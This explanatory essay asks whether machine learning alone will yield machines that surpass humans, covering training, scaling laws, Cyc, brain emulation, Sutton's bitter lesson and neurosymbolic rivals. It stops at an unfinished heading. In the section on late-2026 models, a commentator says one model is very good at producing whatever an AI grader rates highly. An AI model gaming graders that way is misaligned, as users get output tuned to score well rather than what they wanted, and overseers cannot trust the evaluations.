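# Whether machine learning alone will produce machines that surpass humans, and how forecasts rely on methods not yet invented

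## What the question asks

Machine learning means building a computer system by adjusting it on data or experience instead of writing its rules by hand. Almost every leading artificial intelligence (AI) system of 2026 uses it, mostly in the form of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Some researchers expect machine learning to lead to machines that do most human jobs better than people do. Others think it lacks something necessary, but some of them still expect such machines within decades because they expect somebody to invent the missing part.

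This topic combines two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether machine learning, given enough computation and data, is sufficient to produce machines that surpass people. Experiments can provide evidence on this because the technique already exists. The second is what a forecaster may assume about methods that do not exist yet, which no experiment can test because nobody has described them. The answer to the first question does not determine when a forecaster expects such machines. Someone who thinks learning is insufficient may still predict an early date because they expect a breakthrough, while someone who thinks it is sufficient in principle may predict a late date because the necessary computation or data could be out of reach for a long time.

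### How a model is trained

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that stand for words or pixels, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and outputs other numbers, which in a language model are probabilities for the next word. Engineers call the multipliers weights, or parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. They start out random, so the output is nonsense until training changes them.

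In pretraining, the network reads a very large body of human text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program scores each prediction with a loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.61 if p was 0.2 and about 0.69 if p was 0.5. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, using the rule w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Nobody programs in grammar or geography, and the network learns them to the extent that they help it predict.

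Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards, and it doesn't need example answers to copy. The network attempts a task, such as writing code, and a scoring procedure returns a reward, perhaps 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training program then changes the weights so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship, lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (work on getting a model to do what people intend) as the research behind the model.

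Strictly speaking, only the weights are learned. People still choose the layout of the network, the text, the formula for the loss, the tasks for reinforcement learning and the rule that scores them. They also design the harness, the software around the finished model that passes it instructions, lets it run programs or browse the web, and returns the results. Harnesses affect performance. OpenAI attributes a 1.9-fold speed-up on one web-browsing benchmark to its new model and a revised harness together.

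### Three readings of "learning alone"

The claim that machine learning alone will produce machines that surpass humans can be read in three ways. The narrowest reading covers only the current recipe, in which a large neural network is pretrained on human data, trained further by reinforcement learning, run with tools, and then scaled up with more computation, data and parameters. A looser reading allows any deep learning, including network designs and training methods quite unlike today's, as long as the system's abilities come from the learned network. The loosest allows any method in which the system learns, with or without neural networks. The essay *Foom & Doom 2* describes machine learning as "a very big category", and a bigger one still if it includes algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

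These don't quite nest inside one another, because the current recipe includes tools, and many tools are ordinary software with no learning in it.

A language model that calls a proof checker shows why this matters. Mathematicians write proofs in the programming language Lean so that a computer can check each step. The model writes a proof in Lean, and the checker either accepts it or reports where it fails so that the model can try again. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops the language, lists two examples in its timeline for 2025. One is Aristotle, a mathematical AI system from the company Harmonic that works with Lean, and the other is a Lean proof that resolved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

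A far bigger case followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers.

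Claude supplied much of the argument and, by Alpöge's own account, outpaced him near the end. But language models make mistakes, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out, and no person could check 17 million lines by hand. Confidence in the result comes from Lean, which tests every deduction against rules of logic that programmers wrote into it, rather than rules it learned from data. People also wrote the formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that added it to Mathlib, and the certifiers confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

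This is a success for the current recipe, which is a trained network running with tools. It is also a limited counterexample to the claim that deep learning would succeed by itself, without hand-written logic. It shows only how this proof came to be trusted, and a later network might be reliable enough to need no checker. Under the loosest reading, the event counts in favour because the system certainly learned, unless "alone" means that every component has to be learned.

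Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted the mathematician Alpöge's long, expert-guided work with Claude with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Expert guidance matters a good deal to whether the machine has surpassed people, though it matters little to whether the method is machine learning.

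### What counts as surpassing people

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of experts run in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" by output, as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They chose the term over "human-level intelligence", which tends to provoke resistance, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which might have tied the survey to one camp. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom conceded that they might have done better to specify whether "most professions" means most kinds of job or the jobs that most working people do.

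The survey had one question about machines that match people and a later one about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Surpassing people, in the plain sense of doing most human professions better than they do, falls between those two standards.

Other definitions are stricter. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, AI Impacts' catalogue of published arguments, uses one from a 2016 survey, which requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines would fail that test if they fell short on a single task, even though this would barely affect a count of the professions they could perform. They would also fail if they did superb work at ten times the wage bill. None of these definitions requires consciousness. AI Impacts leaves out arguments that a machine might perform like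 a person but lack some inner feature, because, following the philosopher David Chalmers, it reasons that such machines would transform the world either way.

AGI usually means a system at or above human level across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. This largely overlaps with surpassing people at their professions, but a system could qualify as AGI and still be unable to do the physical work that nursing and plumbing require.

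Winning at a single task is weaker evidence than either. No mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the work with Claude went beyond what people had done on that task. But mathematicians also choose which problems to work on, teach, and explain proofs so that others can build on them. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, thinks no human yet fully understands this proof. Alpöge also directed the project towards a promising approach, so the machine did not work "unaided", as the stricter definition requires it to.

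### Known and unknown methods

A known method is one that at least one researcher could describe today, even if nobody has made it work. An unknown method is one that nobody can yet describe. This distinction follows a questionnaire in which Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. After a list of named approaches, they added an option for methods "currently known to at least one investigator" and another for methods "currently completely unknown".

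Known methods include much more than the current recipe. Whole brain emulation, or copying the structure of a brain into software, was on the list, and it counts as known even though nobody has done it with a human brain. So if the current recipe stalls, a new invention may not be needed, because a method that a researcher described long ago, and that never worked well, might start to work.

An unknown method can also be a form of machine learning. *Foom & Doom 2* is partly about "brain-like AGI", a kind of machine learning that does not exist yet and that would use the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. If somebody built it, that would show that machine learning in the loosest sense is sufficient, but it would not support the narrower claim that current methods are. A forecaster who gives a date for brain-like AGI is therefore relying on both machine learning and an unknown method.

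Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the clearest statement of the view that known methods may be enough. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that, in the wording AI Impacts quotes, would replicate human behaviour without "qualitatively new ideas about 'how intelligence works'". This definition rules out only the need for a discovery about the nature of intelligence, so prosaic AGI could still take enormous engineering effort, with larger computers, better data and many refinements to training. Christiano said that building it now seemed possible, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will be built.

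AI Impacts borrows his phrase to define "current methods" and admits that the definition is imprecise. As a result, people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether a method is new. The transformer, the network design behind most large language models, dates from 2017. Someone who calls it a new method will conclude that the techniques of 2016 were not enough to build Claude, while someone who calls it a better way of doing what neural networks already did will conclude that they were. The set of known methods also grows as people invent more, so "known methods will suffice" was a bolder claim in 2016 than it is in 2026, and a forecast that relies on it needs a date.

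### From Turing's child machine to late 2026

The idea of teaching a machine instead of programming it is older than the term "artificial intelligence". The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in a typed conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the program. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter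 who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that fixes it.

Turing proposed to educate the child machine partly by reward and punishment. Events shortly before a punishment would become less likely to recur, and events shortly before a reward more likely, which is close to how engineers describe reinforcement learning today. He noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so there has to be another channel, such as language. Training today is similarly divided between pretraining, which supplies a correction at every word, and reinforcement learning, which may supply one score for a whole attempt. Turing left open how much to build in at the start. The child machine could be as simple as possible, or it could contain a complete system of logical inference. Claude working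 with Lean resembles the second kind, except that the logic sits in a separate program.

For decades most AI researchers tried to describe intelligence explicitly rather than have machines learn from data. The 1955 proposal that launched the field, which Müller and Bostrom quote, started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Researchers wrote such descriptions, including rules of logic, search procedures and, by the 1980s, "expert systems" that stored a specialist's knowledge as long lists of if-then statements. The first trainable neural networks date from the late 1950s, and backpropagation, the procedure for working out how each weight affects the loss, from the 1970s and 1980s, but for decades neural networks lacked enough data and computing power. The field turned to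 them after 2012, when a deep network won a large image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The change was still easy to miss, and in Müller and Bostrom's survey more respondents picked cognitive science than neural networks as a likely contributor.

By late November 2026 the leading AI systems were very capable but very uneven. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days. Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. On 2 November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional work in eleven high-value fields, including chip design, law and finance, on which the best model scored 12%. The score shows that the best systems still got much demanding work wrong, but it does not compare them with working professionals. The benchmark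 also deliberately excludes government, real estate and insurance, so it does not represent "most human professions". Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but described it as bad at software engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for a user's hardest projects. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that it solves extremely hard problems, but finds that it struggles to work out what the user wanted and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

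## The argument that machine learning is the only promising route

One way to argue that machine learning will produce machines that surpass people is to rule out everything else. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. If machines ever surpass people at most professions, some method will have produced them.
2. The candidates are hand-written knowledge, copying the brain, simulated evolution, designed cognitive architectures, and machine learning.
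3. The first four have stalled. Nobody can write down enough knowledge by hand or measure a brain closely enough to copy it, evolution needs too much computation, and a cognitive architecture does little until somebody fills it with knowledge.
4. Machine learning keeps improving as computation and data grow.
5. So machine learning is the only promising route.
6. So machine learning will produce machines that surpass people.

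The first premise is hard to deny, because "method" covers anything anybody might do. The list in the second premise is more doubtful, because it omits combinations of the listed methods and methods nobody has thought of. Ruling out a listed method makes both the remaining listed methods and the unknown ones more likely.

The third premise assumes that a stalled method will not recover, but that depends on why it stalled. Around 1980, the same assumption would have ruled out neural networks. In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls that enthusiasm for them cooled for over a decade after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique in 1969. AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021), part of a long-running Stanford study of AI, recounts that expert systems, which used hand-coded knowledge,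 easily beat the general-purpose methods of the time until there was enough data and processing power for those methods to work well.

### Hand-written knowledge and the Cyc project

The largest test of hand-written knowledge was Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His earlier programs had used hand-written rules to make promising discoveries, but then stopped finding new ones. He concluded that a machine needs common sense before it can learn much, and set out to supply it. His staff wrote everyday facts as axioms, which are statements in formal logic, and a program called an inference engine derived further facts from them. By 1995, the project had used a person-century of work and held about a million hand-written axioms covering roughly 100,000 concepts (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*).

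Lenat always intended Cyc, the most ambitious project in hand-written knowledge, to move on to machine learning. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a summary of the plan, in which people would prime a "knowledge pump" by hand and Cyc would then learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments.

The project never reached that second stage. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts its total at 40 years, 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Those person-years are two-thirds of the 3,000 implied by Turing's estimate for programming a conversational machine by hand.

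Cyc did work in a narrower sense. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a commercial use in which Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit together know each other. The approach is attractive because anyone can check such an inference. But somebody had to think of the rule and write it down, and common sense contains an enormous number of rules like it.

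Cyc's failure may not show that hand-written knowledge fails in general, because Cyc was one project with one design, and outsiders could barely examine it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that its closed nature may explain its lukewarm reception outside Lenat's company. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a "magnificent experiment" but admits that he never managed to use it. Marcus insists, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, that somebody still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense, whatever happens to Cyc.

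The more damaging evidence against Cyc's approach is that language models picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, without anyone writing axioms, although they apply it unreliably. Lenat himself ended up arguing for combining language models with formal reasoning. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) accept that language models have uncanny abilities but object that their output is plausible, not necessarily correct. Cyc's record is good evidence against writing all of a machine's knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence against writing some of it.

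### Copying the brain

Whole brain emulation would copy something that is already intelligent, so it would not require an understanding of intelligence. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

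To build an emulation, researchers have to record the activity of neurons in a living brain, map the connections between them (the map is called a connectome), and run a model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues found very uneven progress across species:

| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half the nervous system | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
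| Fruit fly | Complete for adults of both sexes, at least for the brain | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Mostly single circuits, such as eye control |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Up to a million, about 1% of the brain | Proof of concept |
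| Human | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Very small regions, in clinical settings | Simplified runs that test whether computers can cope |

A wiring map of an animal's nervous system is evidently not enough to model the animal well. The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its first wiring map in 1986. Yet four decades later, no model of the roundworm or any other animal scores well on all ten dimensions that Zanichelli and colleagues use to rate such models.

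Recent work on the fruit fly shows what a wiring map leaves out. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain in which each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. They set the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i as w_ij = k·A_ij, where A_ij is the number of contacts on the map, with a minus sign for inhibitory contacts, and k is a single constant for the whole brain. Every neuron had the same threshold and timing. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026), a Russian article on whether a wiring map is enough to run a brain, points out that only the layout and the contact counts came from the map. A separate trained model had predicted the type of each contact, and the researchers assumed the rest.

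Even so, when the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that makes the fly extend its proboscis, as a fly does when it touches something sweet. They then tested the model's predictions by activating the corresponding cells in living flies. Some predictions held and others failed.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and announced the first brain emulation to produce several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, says the map contains over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections, and that programmers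 had it playing *Doom* within days.

These demonstrations are less impressive than they look. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed the available code for *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it "saw". In other demonstrations, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself by backpropagation, so the results came mostly from training rather than from the biological wiring. In Mineault's view, getting an intact connectome to run the full loop from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

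Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, over 500 times as many as a fly's, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, so today's price would probably be higher, though it may keep falling. Another obstacle is that researchers can't record every neuron in a living mammal, though they can slice and image a dead brain for as long as they like.

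Brain emulation research is still progressing. The effective data rate of neural recording, for example, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. Emulation is far behind machine learning, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, so some of the gap may reflect how little effort has gone into it.

Emulation also increasingly relies on machine learning. Neural networks trace the neurons through the images, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new recordings, along with doubts about whether it's feasible or useful. A model trained only to reproduce brain activity would be both a simulation by the definition above and a product of machine learning.

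### Evolution and cognitive architectures

Simulated evolution keeps a population of candidate programs or networks, changes them at random, scores them, and breeds from the best. Each trial yields only one score for a whole candidate, whereas the gradient used in ordinary training gives a direction in which to adjust each of billions of weights. For large neural networks that difference is decisive, and it's a better reason to set evolution aside than its history of slow progress. But evolution needs no gradient, so it still suits problems without one, such as editing the text of a program.

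A cognitive architecture is a fixed plan for a mind. Soar, which researchers began developing in the early 1980s, has a working memory, long-term memories and a repeating cycle that selects the next action. Such systems have been useful for modelling human psychology, but they had the same problem as Cyc, because their builders usually had to write much of the knowledge for each task. The harness around a 2026 language model has some of the same parts, including stored notes, tools and a loop that chooses what to do next, but the knowledge comes from a trained network.

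### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known case for the fourth premise, that learning keeps improving as computation grows, is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. He thinks researchers keep missing this because they plan as though the computation available to them were fixed. That's nearly true during a single project, when building in expert knowledge helps, but over a longer period computation becomes vastly cheaper and the hand-built knowledge gets in the way.

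In his examples, search and learning beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers tried to capture how experts think, but in 1997 a program relying on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, when search was combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later beat those statistical methods.

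Sutton's essay supports the argument by elimination less than people tend to assume. Sutton names two methods that scale with computation, search and learning, and says that learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. That program belongs to a tradition missing from the list of five candidates. His examples are also mostly from games and perception, where it's easy to tell a right answer from a wrong one. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods keeps outperforming the alternatives, but asks for what range of problems this holds, a question with no agreed answer.

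The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that people still supply the ingenuity, but in different places. His main example was the convolutional network, the design then behind the best image recognition. Its designers built in the assumption that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thought that a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more training. People also chose the layout of each network, designed its training and labelled its examples, and he counted labelling as another way of building in knowledge.

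He also complained about what learning had failed to pick up. One driving system read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't do that, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But working out an object's real colour from a camera image is difficult, and tens of millions of training images had not been enough to teach it.

Some of Brooks's practical objections now look weak. He doubted that ever larger training runs were sustainable, but companies went on to pay for far larger ones. His point about human ingenuity has held up better, since people still make the choices that surround training. This doesn't refute Sutton, who wanted people to build in methods of discovery rather than the discoveries themselves. But if past progress depended on a steady supply of new human ideas, a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that the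 supply will continue and will include methods nobody can describe yet, even though the forecast appears to rely only on known ones.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential ones for language models in 2020. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

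L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss remaining even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The other two terms measure the loss added because the model and its training data are finite. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten would take about a hundred times the computation, since computation grows roughly with N times D. The loss would fall by 6%, to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to about 16%.

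Both optimists and sceptics can use this result. The improvement is predictable, which is rare in engineering and lets a company estimate what a very expensive training run will achieve before paying for it. But each further gain costs much more than the last, and the formula predicts only loss, which has little value in itself. A small fall in loss might bring a large new ability or no noticeable one. Marcus made this objection in *Nautilus*, arguing that better word prediction isn't the same as comprehension. He added that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever", unlike the law of gravity.

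Later work has supported the general shape of the scaling laws more than the details. Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in step with model size, contrary to Kaplan's advice to spend extra computation mostly on larger models. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the Chinchilla data and got different constants, including a floor of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. In the same year OpenAI reported a new kind of scaling with its model o1, whose accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily as the company multiplied the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and also as the model spent longer on each problem.

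Marcus had pointed to research suggesting that scaling was already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Models became much better at reasoning after he wrote, which counts against his suggestion that deep learning was hitting a wall. The implications for scaling are less clear, because much of the improvement came from a change in how companies trained the models.

### Are the main alternatives rivals to learning?

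Three alternatives to simply enlarging language models come up most often. Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules or logic. Program synthesis searches for a program that performs a given task. World models predict how an environment will change, often in response to an action, so a system can plan by simulating possible actions.

The neurosymbolic approach is arguably the strongest rival to pure machine learning, and its supporters can cite some successes. At the NetHack Challenge in 2021, where programs explored a dungeon that changes with every game, a purely symbolic system beat the best deep learning entries by about three to one. That year the AI100 panel cited Dr. Fill, a program that combined deep learning with older AI techniques and won a crossword tournament against human champions. The panel thought neurosymbolic AI might make more progress than any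 other approach over the following decade, and that deep learning's dominance might be ending.

Halfway through that decade, deep learning is still dominant, but the combination has done well in mathematics. In February 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry 2, which pairs a language model with a hand-built geometry engine, had solved 84% of the International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and checked in Lean is a much bigger result of the same general type.

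In July 2025, however, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 at the Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language with no proof checker. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's best attempt had relied on formal systems and earned a silver. So language models can solve Olympiad problems without hand-written logic, though it may be indispensable for checking a proof as long as Alpöge's.

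Program synthesis used to mean searching through possible programs according to hand-written rules. Now a language model usually writes the candidate programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically, and starts the next round of changes from the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied repeatedly. AlphaEvolve is a form of simulated evolution, one of the routes the argument rules out, and it works because a trained network proposes better changes than chance would. But it needs a scorer, and many professions have no automatic way to tell good work from bad.

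Almost all current world models use machine learning. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is much simpler than a plumber's work, but it needed very little robot data. Researchers who favour world models often present them as an alternative to language models, and they may be right, but they still propose to use machine learning.

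Most of the promising alternatives therefore contain learning, which supports the claim that learning is the only promising route but also leaves it with little content. If machine learning is defined as loosely as possible, the claim is little more than that a successful system will include some learning, which few critics would dispute. If it means only today's methods scaled up, V-JEPA 2 and similar systems are competitors that the argument by elimination hasn't addressed.

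### From the best route to a sufficient one

Even if the first five steps were sound, the sixth wouldn't follow, because the most promising route may still fail. If four other methods each had a 1% chance of producing machines that surpass people this century, and machine learning had a 10% chance, machine learning would be ten times as promising as any of them but would still probably fail.

The gap comes from the word "if" in the first premise. Elimination can show that the remaining option will succeed, but only if one of the options has to. A detective can reason this way because somebody committed the crime. Nobody has shown that any method will produce machines that surpass people, and an argument that assumes one will assumes much of its conclusion.

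A better version of the argument relies on machine learning's record rather than on ruling out the alternatives. Machine learning has improved steadily across many tasks for more than a decade, and nobody knows of a barrier between its present abilities and the rest of what people do at work. So it will probably keep improving until it can do that work too. This is an ordinary inductive argument, and it doesn't depend on whether Cyc failed or whether anyone ever emulates a mouse brain.

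The argument needs evidence that the measure that is improving tracks the thing being forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus replied in 2022 that not one radiologist had been replaced, partly because the systems worked mostly from images and made little use of patients' written histories. Progress at reading scans was real, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Measuring how well systems do whole jobs, by the standard an employer would accept, would be more useful here than further results on loss or examinations.

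The inputs also have to keep growing. Sutton attributed the success of general methods to the falling price of computation. But AI100 cites an OpenAI estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012, far faster than chips were improving. Companies made up the difference by spending more, which they can't do indefinitely. Human text is limited too. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, if trends continued, between 2026 and 2032 developers would be training on datasets about as large as the entire stock of public human text. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning may get around that limit, but the forecast would then depend on how well those methods work, and no longer on the original scaling curves.

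The lack of a known barrier to progress in machine learning would be strong evidence that there is none if researchers had good theories of what learning can and can't do, and had looked hard for limits without finding any that matter. Without such theories, it is much weaker evidence, because researchers couldn't tell an unknown barrier from no barrier until progress stopped.

Finally, someone has to separate the gains that came from scale from those that came from new ideas. One direct test is to take a network design and training method from several years ago, give it today's computation and data, and compare the result with current systems. If it came close, a forecaster could extend the trend while relying mainly on known methods. If it fell far behind, most of the improvement would have come from new ideas, and the forecast would need more of them to arrive on time.

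## What theory shows about the reach of learning

Nobody can predict from theory how capable a particular training run will make a system, which is one reason companies rely on scaling laws fitted to earlier runs. But researchers have arguments and theorems about what learning can do in principle. Some seem to show that it can reach human level, and others that it can't.

### The human brain as an existence proof

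The simplest argument that a machine could do human work is that brains already do it. A brain is a physical object weighing about 1.4 kilograms and running on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics allow something of that size and power to practise law or repair a boiler. This argument extends to computers only if a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters for the work. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though it might take vastly more time. Many AI researchers accept something like Deutsch's principle, but nobody has proved it.

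Even with that premise, the argument shows only that some program would work. It supports machine learning in particular only if brains get their abilities by learning, and people disagree about how much of that ability is learned.

One argument for learning is that the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a full list of connections would need about 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

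But the rest need not have come from experience, because a short rule can generate an elaborate pattern, and genes could encode rules such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type". The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from such inherited wiring rather than from clever learning after birth. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error. In his view, the genome's small size forces evolution to find compact rules that work in many circumstances.

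Evolution could count as learning, since it adjusts genomes according to how well animals survive. On that view, the brain shows that learning can reach human level, but only with hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If learning means only what happens within a lifetime, the brain shows that learning can do this when it starts from a very good inherited design. On either definition, the brain doesn't show that gradient descent on text can replace that inherited design.

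### What a network can represent

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in his essay *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006, updated 2012) that a microprocessor can be seen as a recurrent neural network, one whose outputs feed back into it. An artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, can calculate 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ and output 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. It then outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, just like the circuit element called a NAND gate, and engineers can build all of a processor's logic out of NAND gates. So if any program can do a lawyer's job, some network with the right weights can do it too.

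The existence of suitable weights does not show that training would find them. Recurrent networks had the same computational power in the 1980s and mostly failed on real problems. Training sends a correction backwards through the network's earlier time steps, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.003% of the correction is left after 100 steps. If the factor is 1.1, the correction grows nearly 14,000-fold. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published a design called long short-term memory, which let corrections travel back almost unchanged. Schmidhuber reports that it learned to recognise strings made of equal numbers of a's, b's and c's from examples with at most ten of each letter, and then handled strings with a thousand of each. Earlier networks could have represented that solution, but making it easy to learn took a new idea about training.

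### AIXI, a learner with unlimited computation

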